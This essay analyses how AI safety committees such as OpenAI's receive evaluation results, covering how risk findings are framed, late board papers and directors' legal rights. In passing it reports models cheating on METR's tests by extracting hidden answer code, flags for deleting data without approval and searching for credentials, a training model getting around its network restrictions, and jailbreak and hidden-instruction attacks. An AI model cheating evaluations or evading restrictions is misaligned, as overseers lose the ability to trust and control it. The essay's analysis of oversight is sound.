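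A company can sometimes give an honest explanation for a missing result. In its February 2026 public report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic explained that Apollo had not provided a formal assessment. The model had so often remarked that it might be in a test that Apollo doubted it could learn much without a lot more work. This differs from the silence in Dye's model because the report names an outside organisation that the board could ask.

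Results also depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting the best performance out of a model, for example with better prompts, more tools or extra training. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, wrote in April 2025 that it had tested OpenAI's o3 in a relatively short time and with simple tools, and that more elicitation would probably improve performance. That August, OpenAI trained a version of its open-weight gpt-oss models to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and reported that even this version did not reach the High threshold. OpenAI says the Safety Advisory Group reviewed this work. A low score after that much effort is far more reassuring than the same score from a quick test, so the committee's papers should report the effort next to the score.

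The number of attempts also matters. A model that breaks into a practice network in 3 runs out of 40 has a success rate of 7.5%. If attempts are independent, an attacker who can try ten times has about a 54% chance of succeeding at least once. A committee that sees only the 7.5% figure may conclude that the model is rarely dangerous.

How a company treats failed runs can raise or lower a score. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported a score of 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of bug fixing. It disclosed that it had used 477 of the 500 tasks, the ones it had checked would work on its own systems. If the 23 missing tasks had counted as failures, the score would have been 71.5%. A company wants a high score on a test like this but a low one on a danger test, where it has an incentive to count failed runs as failures. If 12 of the 40 runs in the network example had crashed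 because of a broken tool, counting them as failures would give 7.5%, while leaving them out would give 3 out of 28, or 10.7%. The committee should get both figures and the number of crashes.

Committee papers also need to list which safety monitors were running, or directors can't know whether an absence of alarms means anything. OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors, for example, did not run on the evaluations behind the July 2026 Hugging Face attack. In a briefing that month, the Safety and Security Committee could truthfully have been told that these monitors had raised no alarm about the tests, though it isn't public whether the committee received such a briefing.

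## How risk findings are worded and summarised

Two accurate wordings of the same result can lead a committee to different decisions, even if the paper leaves nothing out. Public documents about recent OpenAI models contain good examples. None of these documents is a committee paper or shows an intent to mislead, and they usually include enough information for a reader to work out the other wordings.

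### Success or failure, level or change

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in cyber jailbreak tests, which try to trick a model into giving hacking help that it should refuse. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. In other words, Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of the requests and Sol 41%.

A committee that saw only the 91.5% figure would probably conclude that the safeguard works and move on, whereas one that saw only the 8.5% would know that about one request in twelve got past the model, and someone might ask what help the attacker received.

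The improvement also looks bigger when it is measured by failure rates. Astra's refusal rate is about 1.6 times Sol's, but Sol's failure rate is nearly five times Astra's. An executive who wanted a flattering paper could report Astra's performance as a success rate and its improvement over Sol as a drop in failures: "Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, and failures are down by 79%."

The committee cannot tell from either percentage how hard the requests were. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fixed set of jailbreak prompts that attacker models wrote to get past GPT models. OpenAI expected older models to score lower because the prompts were designed to break them. If the 91.5% comes from this set, part of Astra's lead over Sol comes from the choice of prompts. Shortening the finding to "Astra refuses 91.5% of harmful requests" would also be wrong, since most harmful requests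 are not this carefully designed.

The choice between a level and a change matters more when the event is rare. OpenAI simulated how both models would handle 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, and a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without approval. Astra received 34 serious flags and Sol received 73. A paper could report this as:

- 53% fewer serious flags than the previous model.
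- A fall from 0.135% of tasks to 0.063%.
- One serious flag in about 1,600 tasks, or more than 600 in a million.

A committee might infer from these figures that the problem is half solved, that it was always negligible, or that the company should expect a steady stream of incidents. The change is the right figure for deciding whether to replace Sol with Astra, but deciding whether to give any such model access to important systems requires the level and the number of tasks. The total also does not show an exception, which is that flags for searching for credentials were more frequent with Astra.

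### Averages, worst cases and ratings

OpenAI's accounts of Astra use the figure of 8.5% for two different results. One is the share of jailbreak requests that the model didn't refuse. The other is the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in tests with the security firm Gray Swan, which hid malicious instructions in material the model would read while working. If each independent attempt had an 8.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 15 would be 74%, so a director needs to know how many attempts the figure covers.

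An average can also hide differences between easy and hard tasks. The security lab Irregular tested Astra's ability to break into real software and hardware, and Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, or 38%. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, it solved 63% of the easy challenges, 39% of the hard ones and none in the top category, Elite. Reporting only the average or only the Elite result could understate the risk, because some of the successful attacks used previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, and one such attack could do more harm than dozens of easy successes.

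A rating simplifies a finding further. OpenAI gave Astra a multiple-choice test of practical knowledge relevant to making biological weapons, with an indicative danger threshold of 80%. Astra scored 63%, but it had refused many questions, and a model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it correctly. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, the score was 90%. If a paper said only whether Astra was above or below the threshold, the result would depend entirely on how refusals were counted.

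OpenAI rated Astra High for biological and chemical risk. The rating covers a virology score of 56%, far above its threshold of 31%, and a laboratory protocols score of 41%, below its threshold of 54%. OpenAI published both scores. Ratings are useful because they determine which safeguards the company must have, and few directors would know how to interpret 56% in virology. But directors can't tell from the rating alone whether the decision was close.

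### Where the uncertainty appears

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published at Astra's launch on 3 September, has a paragraph without caveats on why Astra is "better aligned" than Sol. The later text of the system card has a nearly identical paragraph but adds a sentence about the limitations from evaluation awareness, meaning that a model may behave differently because it suspects it is being tested. OpenAI expanded the card's discussion of limitations on 9 September.

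Much further down the card, Apollo Research reports that Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in about half of the samples at the highest effort setting. Apollo considers the low rates of misbehaviour in its brief tests weak evidence about the model's alignment either way. A director who read only the overview wouldn't know this. However, OpenAI does include some bad news in the overview, with a point on how Astra's reasoning has become harder to monitor.

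Sometimes the uncertainty is so large that a single number is misleading wherever the caveat appears. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and the result depended on how METR scored those attempts.

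| Treatment of cheating | Estimate | 95% interval | What a committee might infer from this estimate alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Nothing new, so existing safeguards will do |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | A large jump, to nearly two weeks of full-time work |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given | The model may be close to automating AI research |

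According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest estimate puts Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. METR considered none of the three estimates robust. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend.

The 11.3-hour figure is the best choice for the headline, since METR uses the same method for every model and didn't pick it to suit this one. But that method counts cheating as ordinary failure, and the cheating may be the most important finding for a safety committee. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software setup.

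### "Cannot rule out" and "meets"

OpenAI changed its wording on Astra's cyber abilities twice in under four weeks. On 7 August, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level for Astra. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it cited preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" the threshold. By 1 September, OpenAI believed that Astra "meets" it.

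The change in wording seems to reflect new evidence, because OpenAI ran more tests between the two statements. In the expert-led tests it cited in September, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and turned them into a working attack. OpenAI had also acted on the weaker wording by pausing internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls.

A committee that heard only "cannot rule out" would have had to guess the probability, because the phrase is accurate at both 3% and 80%. Axios' September report, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, described the August statement as saying that Astra "could meet" the threshold, which sounds a little more likely. Sherman Kent, a CIA analyst, described the problem with such phrases in 1964. His colleagues had agreed in 1951 that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility", and he later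 found that the odds they had in mind ranged from 20% to 80%.

"Cannot rule out" also leaves open who has the burden of proof. If the company must show that a model is safe, the phrase is a reason to wait. But if the committee must show that the model is dangerous, management can use the phrase to argue that nothing has been established. A committee with that burden would have had no reason to act on Astra until 25 days after OpenAI's first statement.

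### What the framing experiments found

A framing effect occurs when people choose differently because the same facts are described differently. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One would save 200 for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most students (72%) chose the certain option, but only 22% chose it when the researchers described it as 400 people dying.

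People took more risk when the certain option was described as a loss. A paper that describes a delay as the certain loss of a launch date could therefore make directors more willing to risk a release.

Physicians were swayed by how a risk was worded, despite their expertise. Barbara McNeil and colleagues (1982) asked them to imagine having lung cancer and to choose between surgery, which carried a 10% risk of death around the operation, and radiation, which carried no such immediate risk. About 84% chose surgery when they saw the figures as survival rates, but only about half did when they saw them as death rates.

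Later studies have also found the effect, though it is smaller than in the original study. Klein and colleagues (2014) repeated the disease problem with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples and found an effect of about 0.6 standard deviations, roughly half the original. If people would otherwise split evenly between two options, an effect of that size means about 37% choose a given option under one wording and 63% under the other. Steiger and Kühberger (2018) reanalysed an older meta-analysis to correct for publication bias and estimated the effect at 0.52 standard deviations.

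Some of this effect may come from readers making reasonable inferences. David Mandel (2014) argued that people take "200 will be saved" to mean at least 200, and in his experiments the effect disappeared when the text specified exactly 200. Other researchers have found that it persists even then. A director could also reasonably wonder why management chose to report refusals instead of failures.

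The experiments used single hypothetical choices, whereas a committee can discuss a paper and ask questions. Peters and colleagues (2006) found that people who are good with numbers were less affected by whether a student's exam result was given as the percentage correct or incorrect. Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano would presumably convert 91.5% into 8.5% easily, but they can't work out a probability from "may meet" or the underlying cases from an average.

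### The slide from Columbia's last flight

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had hit its left wing during launch. While the shuttle was in orbit, a group of engineers called the Debris Assessment Team estimated the damage and presented the results on slides from Boeing.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) reproduces a slide titled "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". A busy manager could take this to mean that the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles were safer than the calculations suggested. Edward Tufte, a Yale expert on presenting information, pointed out that "conservatism" referred to the choice of test models, not to the predicted damage.

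The most important fact, that the foam was far larger than anything tested, was at the bottom of the slide. The engineers estimated its volume at 1,920 cubic inches, 640 times that of the 3-cubic-inch pieces used in the tests behind their model (later analysis reduced the ratio to 400). Tufte suggested a different title, "Review of Test Data Indicates Irrelevance of Two Models". He also counted five uses of "significant" or "significantly", with meanings that ranged from barely detectable to fatal.

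The Mission Management Team, which made decisions during the space shuttle Columbia's final flight, spent three minutes discussing a briefing that had taken 40 minutes, even after cuts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that when engineers condense an analysis to fit a slide or standard form, "information is inevitably lost". It thought a senior manager could easily read one of the briefing's slides without realising that lives were at risk.

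A better slide might not have saved the crew. The board also criticised managers for refusing the engineers' request for images of the wing, and the team's leader for rushing to a conclusion she already held. Spaceflight Now reports that managers and engineers differed in their level of concern by the Friday after launch, well before the briefing. The slide was also about tiles, while investigators traced the accident to a hole in the carbon panels along the front edge of the wing.

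### Remedies for misleading wording

The easiest remedy is to print both frames, as in "out of 1,000 such requests, Astra would refuse 915 and fail to refuse 85." Seeing both may not make readers neutral. In a study by Armstrong and colleagues (2002), people waiting for jury duty saw graphs of survival, deaths, or both, and answered questions about preventive surgery. Those who saw both graphs answered much like those who saw only survival. But they understood the figures better than people who saw only deaths, and a committee with both numbers can at least notice the difference.

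A fixed template for risk findings stops management from choosing the most flattering format each time. The best evidence for templates comes from medicine. Starmer and colleagues (2014) found that medical errors fell by 23% at nine hospitals after doctors adopted a standard format for handing over patients. The programme also included training, and there was no control group, so the format may account for only part of the fall. NASA also had standard forms, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that many of its hazard reports still relied on words like "believed".

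A template for a safety committee should therefore require figures for attempts, failures, the worst case and the previous model's result, and a probability next to any phrase like "cannot rule out". Budescu and colleagues (2014) tested this in 24 countries with the terms that the UN's climate panel uses for probability. Readers' interpretations were closer to the official meanings when a numerical range accompanied the words. METR's results for Sol suggest that the template should also require a statement of whether another reasonable scoring rule would change the answer, since the form would otherwise have shown only 11.3 hours.

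The committee could also require a summary written by the people who did the analysis. This may not prevent misleading wording, since Boeing's own engineers supplied the slide with the misleading title in the Columbia case. Analysts can know their work too well to see what an outsider will miss. They are better placed to catch errors that others introduce when shortening a paper, so it may be enough for them to sign the final version. No experiment seems to have tested this on safety reports.

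The board's main example of written dissent was Naval Reactors, the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme. It requires formal written reports, doesn't accept slides instead, and encourages minority opinions. If nobody disagrees, management has to examine the proposal critically itself. The Navy had run its reactors for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident, but it also had strict engineering and an independent technical authority, so the record can't be attributed to dissent alone. NASA had an anonymous reporting system, but minority views still had difficulty reaching the top of the agency.

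Genuine dissent probably works better than an assigned devil's advocate. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2002) found that groups whose members really disagreed were less inclined to look only for information that supported their first choice, and that an appointed critic helped less. At OpenAI, a dissenting opinion in the Safety Advisory Group may never reach the Safety and Security Committee. A rule that lets any member attach one unedited page would take little effort. In the Columbia case, an engineer could have used such a page to put the 640-fold difference in the first line.

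## Late papers and meeting dates

Suppose a safety committee meets every 28 days and receives its papers three days before each meeting. At one meeting, a director notices that nobody has tested whether the new model's safeguards survive fine-tuning by customers. The test would take ten days. The launch would have to wait 28 days if the committee can make decisions only at its meetings, or ten days if it can also decide between them. If the papers had arrived two weeks before the meeting and the director had asked for the test within the first four days, the result would have been ready for the meeting without delaying the launch.

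Suppose papers arrive L days before the meeting, a director asks a question r days after that, and the answer takes T days. The answer is ready in time if r + T is no more than L. Otherwise, the launch is delayed by r + T − L days if the committee can decide between meetings, or until the next meeting if it can't. When papers come three days ahead, even a director who asks the day they arrive saves only three of the ten days the answer takes.

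Whether a question is worth asking can depend on how long the answer takes. In the earlier invented example, one release in twenty was dangerous, a safe release brought a benefit of 1, and a dangerous one did harm of 10. Suppose the ten-day test always identifies a dangerous model, and a safe release loses 2% of its benefit for each day of delay.

| What the committee does | Average gain per release |
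|---|---|
| Approves without the test | 0.45 |
| Asks for the test and waits 28 days | 0.42 |
| Asks for the test and waits 10 days | 0.76 |
| Asks for the test early enough to avoid a delay | 0.95 |

A committee that has to wait 28 days does slightly better by not asking. Reasonable directors could therefore drop a good question solely because of meeting dates, even though management has hidden nothing and the papers are accurate.

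Members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) should be less sensitive to delay than this, because they may not count stockholders' lost profits as a cost. They can still count what users lose by waiting. If that loss were 1% a day, the 28-day wait would still give an average gain of 0.68, so the committee should ask.

A delay also hurts management, usually more than it hurts the committee. Sending papers late therefore helps management only when the committee is likely to give in. If executives expect the directors to wait for an answer regardless of the date, sending the papers late only risks losing a month of sales.

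### Held back or unfinished

A paper can be late because someone held it back or because the tests weren't finished. The committee can often tell which by asking for three dates: when the last test ended, when staff completed the paper, and when management sent it. If the tests and the paper were finished about three weeks before the meeting but management sent the paper only three days before, management had it for most of that time. If the last test ended the night before the meeting, nobody held the result back, but someone chose a launch date that left the committee no time to consider it.

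Lawyers and internal reviewers can easily take two weeks over a paper, so the dates alone don't prove intent. Delays would be more suspicious if papers with bad news regularly took longer than papers with good news. There is some evidence that companies delay bad news to investors. In *Do Managers Withhold Bad News?*, Kothari, Shu and Wysocki (2009) found that share prices reacted more strongly to companies' bad news than to their good news. They took this as a sign that managers let bad news build up while good news leaked out early.

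A careful team will repeat an alarming test before reporting it, so bad safety results would take longer to reach the committee even if everyone were honest. That explanation mostly doesn't apply to bad earnings that are reported late. Management can deal with this delay by sending the committee a short notice, on the day a test first goes badly, saying what happened and that staff are repeating the test. The committee can then plan an extra meeting.

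A committee can still have enough time to review late tests if the company postpones the launch too. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed its first open-weight model in years, which anyone would be able to download and run. Sam Altman wrote that the company needed to run more safety tests and was "not yet sure how long it will take us", according to Samaa TV. He explained that the company couldn't take the weights back once they were public. The model came out on 5 August, 25 days after his post. A company can withdraw a hosted model if a late test goes badly, so the case for finishing the tests before launch is strongest for open weights.

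### How long testers get

The best known case of a fixed launch date is OpenAI's release of GPT-4o in May 2024. The Washington Post reported that July that OpenAI had squeezed its main safety tests into one week to meet the date. One person told the newspaper that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. A member of OpenAI's preparedness team said that a week was enough to complete the tests, but admitted that the timing was tight and that the company was rethinking its approach. A spokeswoman said that OpenAI hadn't cut corners, but that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

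In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testing time at OpenAI had shrunk more generally. Eight OpenAI staff and outside testers told the newspaper they had "just days" for evaluations that would normally take several months, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025). Testers had six months for GPT-4. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a current tester who thought the company should be more cautious with newer models, not less. METR, an outside tester, had notably less time with OpenAI's o3 than with o1, according to TechTwisted's *AI Safety Concerns Rise as OpenAI's Testing Partner Reveals Limited Evaluation Time*.

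OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, The Decoder reported. The reply is partly fair, because if automation cuts a follow-up test from ten days to two, a director can request one on the day the papers arrive and have the result before the meeting. But a tester told the Financial Times that some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities had emerged only two months into testing. Automation doesn't obviously speed up such discoveries, which depend on people trying things that nobody had thought to include in a test.

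The Decoder also covered a dispute over testing checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved before training is complete. A former technical employee called it bad practice to test a checkpoint and then release a later version. OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. A strict rule on submission dates would probably lead to more checkpoint testing, because it is one of the few ways to get papers to a committee a fortnight early without delaying the launch. The committee could accept early checkpoint results if staff repeated the most important tests on the final version and reported any differences.

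Less is publicly known about testing time for models released in 2026. In its public February report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic acknowledged that staff under time pressure had used the model to help debug the software used to evaluate it, and noted the risk that a misaligned model could influence the tests meant to measure it. Apollo Research's outside tests of OpenAI's Astra were also brief.

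Astra had a longer final review than GPT-4o. On 7 August, OpenAI first warned about the model's cyber capabilities and promised to test more and slow down development before any release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI began releasing Astra 27 days later, on 3 September. Testing had started before August, so the full testing period was longer. But a committee on a 28-day cycle would have met only once between the first public warning and the launch. OpenAI's assessment went from "cannot rule out" to "meets" in that time, so the papers for such a meeting could have been out of date within a week or two.

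OpenAI then held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its own researchers had concerns. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that Saachi Jain, who now heads safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and the company had to balance that against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI announced the delay the day before its annual developer conference, which would have been a convenient time to show off a new model.

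In November OpenAI said it now requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, presented as safety cases (structured arguments that a model is safe enough), and that this slows its releases. ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* summarises the announcement. The 2025 criticism may therefore be out of date, but OpenAI doesn't seem to have published how many days its testers now get.

### Delays caused by the SSC's questions

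Zico Kolter's trial testimony of 12 May 2026 is the best available evidence on whether the committee accepts a tight schedule. He said that the SSC had formally requested two delays, which Lopatto and Field (2026) also reported live from the trial. According to the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes, he also said that its questions had delayed models "in many other times as well".

Kolter had chaired the SSC for about 20 months by then, so the two formal requests averaged roughly one every ten months. Informal delays were evidently more frequent, so counting only the formal requests would miss most of the committee's effect on release dates.

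Kolter's testimony suggests that the SSC doesn't simply give in when a question threatens the launch date, so giving it papers late should be a poor tactic at OpenAI. Kolter had an interest in showing that his committee works, but he was under oath and gave a specific number that OpenAI's records could contradict.

It also suggests that management's papers often lacked something the committee wanted, since the questions wouldn't have delayed anything if every answer had been in the papers or quick to get. Kolter didn't say how late the papers were or how long the answers took, so the cause could be late delivery, missing tests, or questions nobody could have foreseen. The committee could find out by recording, for each question, when it received the papers, when it asked, when it got an answer, and how long the launch was delayed. If two more weeks' notice would have prevented most of the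 delays, an earlier deadline for papers would save management time as well.

All of this happened before the Hugging Face attack and before Astra. Delaying a model may have been easier when the committee wanted a few more days of data than it would be with a large customer waiting for a release.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Drug regulation provides better statistics on what happens when a safety review has a deadline. Under a 1992 law, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects fees from drug companies and in return aims to finish reviews by set deadlines. These are now six months for priority drugs and ten months for most others. For new kinds of drug, that time is counted from the end of a 60-day filing period. A drug isn't approved automatically if the FDA misses the deadline, and the agency can always refuse approval. Its reviewers are therefore in a similar position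 to a committee that can veto a product with a planned launch date.

Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn (2008) studied these reviews in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*. They found that the law had caused approvals to bunch up in the weeks just before the deadlines. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the last two months had:

- 5.5 times the odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8).
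- 4.4 times the odds of a later black-box warning, the FDA's most serious kind (1.2 to 20.5).
- 3.3 times the odds that the manufacturer would later discontinue at least one dosage form (1.5 to 7.5).

The intervals are very wide because few drugs are withdrawn, so a handful of cases can change the result a lot. This mattered when FDA staff wrote to the journal to dispute the data. They argued that the researchers had misclassified some drugs and that the agency's records didn't support the finding on safety. The researchers corrected some of their data but stood by their conclusion.

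In 2012, Carpenter and other colleagues examined a larger set of safety outcomes in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* and again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. Evidence from the FDA's advisory committees suggested to them that deadlines may cut short discussion at the end of a review, which is when a safety committee gets its papers.

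Difficult drugs may take longer to review and also cause more trouble later, so drugs approved near the deadline could have more problems even if nobody rushed. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, looked at dates that have little to do with any particular drug. Approvals in several countries rose in December, at the ends of months and before major holidays, and drugs approved at those times were associated with more serious side effects. This suggests that reviewers rush to meet dates nobody has imposed on them, and it makes difficulty a less convincing explanation, though it doesn't rule it out.

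Deadlines have benefits too. Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that patients gained more years of life from getting drugs sooner under the 1992 law than they lost to drugs that the FDA later withdrew. A safety committee can't assume that faster decisions would also do more good than harm, because a dangerous AI model could do far more harm than one bad drug. But it would be a mistake to assume that each week of delay has no downside.

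### Long papers and busy directors

A director also needs time to read. A 300-page set of papers takes ten hours at two minutes a page. A director with another job who can spare two hours a day will read 60% of it in three days, and may not reach the important page before the meeting. In the formula, a longer paper increases r, so sending papers earlier helps less if they also get longer.

The SSC's members have a lot to cover. When the committee had four members, Kolter said in an interview that it dealt with "the entire swath of safety and security issues" and not just existential risks (Fortune, 2025). The issues ranged from weapons of mass destruction to chatbots that harm people's mental health. Members could split up the reading, as long as each reports any doubts to the others well before the meeting.

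Much of the survey evidence on board papers comes from firms that sell products to improve them. Board Intelligence, a British company that sells software and training for writing board papers, has run surveys, some alone and some with the professional body for company secretaries. They describe papers that commonly run to hundreds of pages, and directors who find them too long or get them too late. The complaints are believable, but Board Intelligence gains customers if directors think their papers are bad, and people with complaints may be more likely to reply. The surveys give a committee reason to track the length and timing of its own papers, but they are not good evidence of how often papers are late elsewhere.

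Some directors receive no papers before a meeting. The board in the Delaware case *Smith v. Van Gorkom* approved the sale of its company this way, at a meeting of about two hours.

### The attorney general's 21 days

The memorandum between OpenAI and the California Attorney General contains a good model for a rule on late papers, but it protects the attorney general and not the SSC. Under paragraph 19, OpenAI's nonprofit must give him at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of four changes:

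1. A change of control of the company.
2. A change to the company's mission in its charter.
3. A charter amendment that removes the nonprofit's sole right to appoint the company's directors, or otherwise materially reduces its special shareholder rights.
4. A move of either headquarters out of California.

Paragraph 20 makes it hard to use up the 21 days with late or incomplete notices. A notice that arrives after 5 p.m., on a weekend or on a holiday counts from the next business day. It must include all the material facts the attorney general needs to evaluate it fully, and it doesn't count as filed if any required information is missing. He can also ask for more information and hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, within reason.

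The rule on incomplete notices is the most useful part. The 21 days don't start until the notice is complete, so the company bears the delay if it sends information late. Otherwise, it could send a one-page notice on the first day and the difficult facts on the twentieth.

Paragraphs 9 to 11, which cover the SSC, contain no such period. The contract that gives the committee its approval right may have one, but OpenAI hasn't published the contract. Paragraph 18 also requires OpenAI to work with the attorney general's office to set an agenda before their regular meetings and to provide timely information. The memorandum has no equivalent requirement for the SSC, which decides on releases.

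Suppose the committee in the first example adopted a 14-day version of this rule. Management sends incomplete papers 14 days before the meeting and the missing test results three days before. The 14 days start when the results arrive, so they end 11 days after the meeting. If the committee decides only at meetings, the launch moves back 28 days. Management's late results, rather than a director's question, cause this delay, so executives would soon learn to send complete papers.

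Completeness is harder to judge for a safety review than for a change of headquarters, because someone could always run another test. A committee that could declare any paper incomplete would have a second veto that it never had to explain. It could avoid this by agreeing the list of required results with management in advance and giving the chair two days to say what is missing. Similarly, the FDA can refuse to accept a seriously incomplete application, and can extend its deadline by three months if a company submits a major amendment during the review.

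The waiting period can delay a release even when nobody asks a question. If testing would otherwise finish three days before the meeting, a 14-day rule adds 11 days. If each day of delay loses 2% of a safe model's benefit, that is a loss of 22%. This is too much for a minor update, so the committee should be able to waive the period when it has read the papers and has no questions.

### When a fix can't wait

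A waiting period could do harm if it applied to urgent safety fixes. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT excessively flattering, including to people with delusions. It began to withdraw the update three days later. If the withdrawal had required 21 days' notice, users would have had the bad version until at least the middle of May. However, notice before the original update might have helped, because OpenAI later wrote that some of its expert testers had felt the model was slightly off.

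The obvious rule is to require notice before the company loosens a restriction or releases something new, but not before it tightens a restriction, stops a model or returns to an earlier version. After a model in training got around its network restrictions on 20 September 2026, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. According to ITHome, it has since built a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. No committee should have to approve such an order first. Management can still tell the committee at once, which takes almost no effort. When OpenAI slowed down Astra in August, it voluntarily informed the White House of its plans, an official told Axios.

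Restarting is different because it brings the risk back. A 21-day notice period would have nearly doubled the 11-day halt, even if OpenAI had sent a complete notice on the first day. That may be too long for a company with most of its research on hold, including some safety research. But OpenAI's decision to resume its cyber evaluations on 7 July, three days after agents had crashed a server, shows why the committee should get some notice. Even two or three days would have given the directors a chance to ask what had changed.

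Some fixes reduce one risk but increase another. A new version of a model might close a security hole but also be better at hacking, or engineers might switch off a faulty safety filter that is blocking calls for help. Management could label almost any update urgent on these grounds. The committee could let such changes go ahead immediately but have them expire at its next meeting unless it approves them. If the committee meets every 28 days, an unjustified exemption would last four weeks at most, provided the company can still go back to the old version.

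## What executives are legally bound to tell a board

An executive who leaves a bad test result out of a committee's papers may be breaking the law as well as company policy. The law of the state where a US company is incorporated generally governs its internal duties. For OpenAI, that is mostly Delaware law, because the nonprofit and the operating company are both Delaware corporations. Many other large companies are also incorporated there. Disputes about these duties usually go to the state's Court of Chancery, where judges decide cases without a jury and can order people to do or stop doing something, as well as to pay damages.

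Directors and officers (the senior executives) are fiduciaries, so they must put the company's interests before their own. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before making decisions, and the duty of loyalty requires them to act honestly and in good faith. A Delaware company can exempt its directors, in its charter, from paying damages for carelessness. Many companies do this, so people who sue directors for damages often have to prove disloyalty or bad faith.

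### Keeping important facts from the board

In 1988 the publisher Macmillan was choosing between takeover bids from Robert Maxwell and the investment firm KKR. Macmillan's chief executive secretly told KKR what Maxwell had offered, and the board chose KKR without knowing this. In *Mills v. Macmillan* (1989), the Delaware Supreme Court treated the chief executive's silence as a fraud on the board and blocked the agreement with KKR.

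The court returned to the subject in 2020 in *City of Fort Myers General Employees' Pension Fund v. Haley* (available on Justia). John Haley, the chief executive of Towers Watson, was negotiating its merger with Willis. Stockholders alleged that one of Willis's investors showed him a plan under which he could earn more than $140 million in three years at the merged company. He could have earned at most about $24 million in his last three years at Towers. They also alleged that he never told his board about the plan, then settled for the smallest improvement in terms that would get the merger through.

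A lower court dismissed the case because the directors already knew that Haley would run a larger company and be paid more. The Supreme Court disagreed because knowing he would get a raise was different from knowing it could be nearly fivefold. It defined a material fact as one "relevant and of a magnitude to be important to directors" when they make a decision with due care. The court also said it didn't matter that the pay plan was only a proposal. Sherry (2020), in *CEO sold out shareholders for higher post-merger comp, plaintiffs alleged*, reported that one judge dissented because he thought the details added nothing material to what the board knew.

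By the same reasoning, a safety committee that knows a model is good at hacking could still lack a material fact if nobody tells it that the model broke into a well-defended network. Calling the result preliminary wouldn't necessarily excuse management's silence. But the definition allows summaries, so executives don't have to forward every transcript.

A withheld test result fits these cases less well when nobody had a secret personal interest. Both sides in *Haley* agreed on a legal test that required the executive to have a material personal interest that he hadn't disclosed. An AI executive may gain from a launch through his shares, but the directors presumably know about them. If he left out a bad result because he honestly thought it was a fluke, the legal test would probably not help the committee. The court in *Haley* was also ruling on allegations, and it did not find that Haley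 had put his own interests first.

### What directors can inspect and rely on

Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law gives directors a stronger right to inspect company records than stockholders have. A director can examine the records for any purpose reasonably related to the job, without waiting for management to volunteer information. If the company refuses, the director can go to the Court of Chancery, where the company has to prove that the purpose is improper.

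Section 141(e) protects a director who relies in good faith on reports from officers, employees or outside experts, if the company chose those people with reasonable care and the director reasonably believes the subject is within their competence. It would probably protect committee members who approved a dangerous model because of a convincing but false summary.

*Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985) is the classic case on the limits of a board's right to rely on executives' reports. Jerome Van Gorkom, the chief executive of Trans Union, gave his board a 20-minute talk about selling the company for $55 a share. The directors had no written analysis of the price and had not read the merger agreement, but they approved the deal that day. The Delaware Supreme Court found them grossly negligent. It ruled that they could not rely on the talk as a report, because Van Gorkom knew too little about the agreement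 and the basis for the price. The defendants later settled for $23.5 million.

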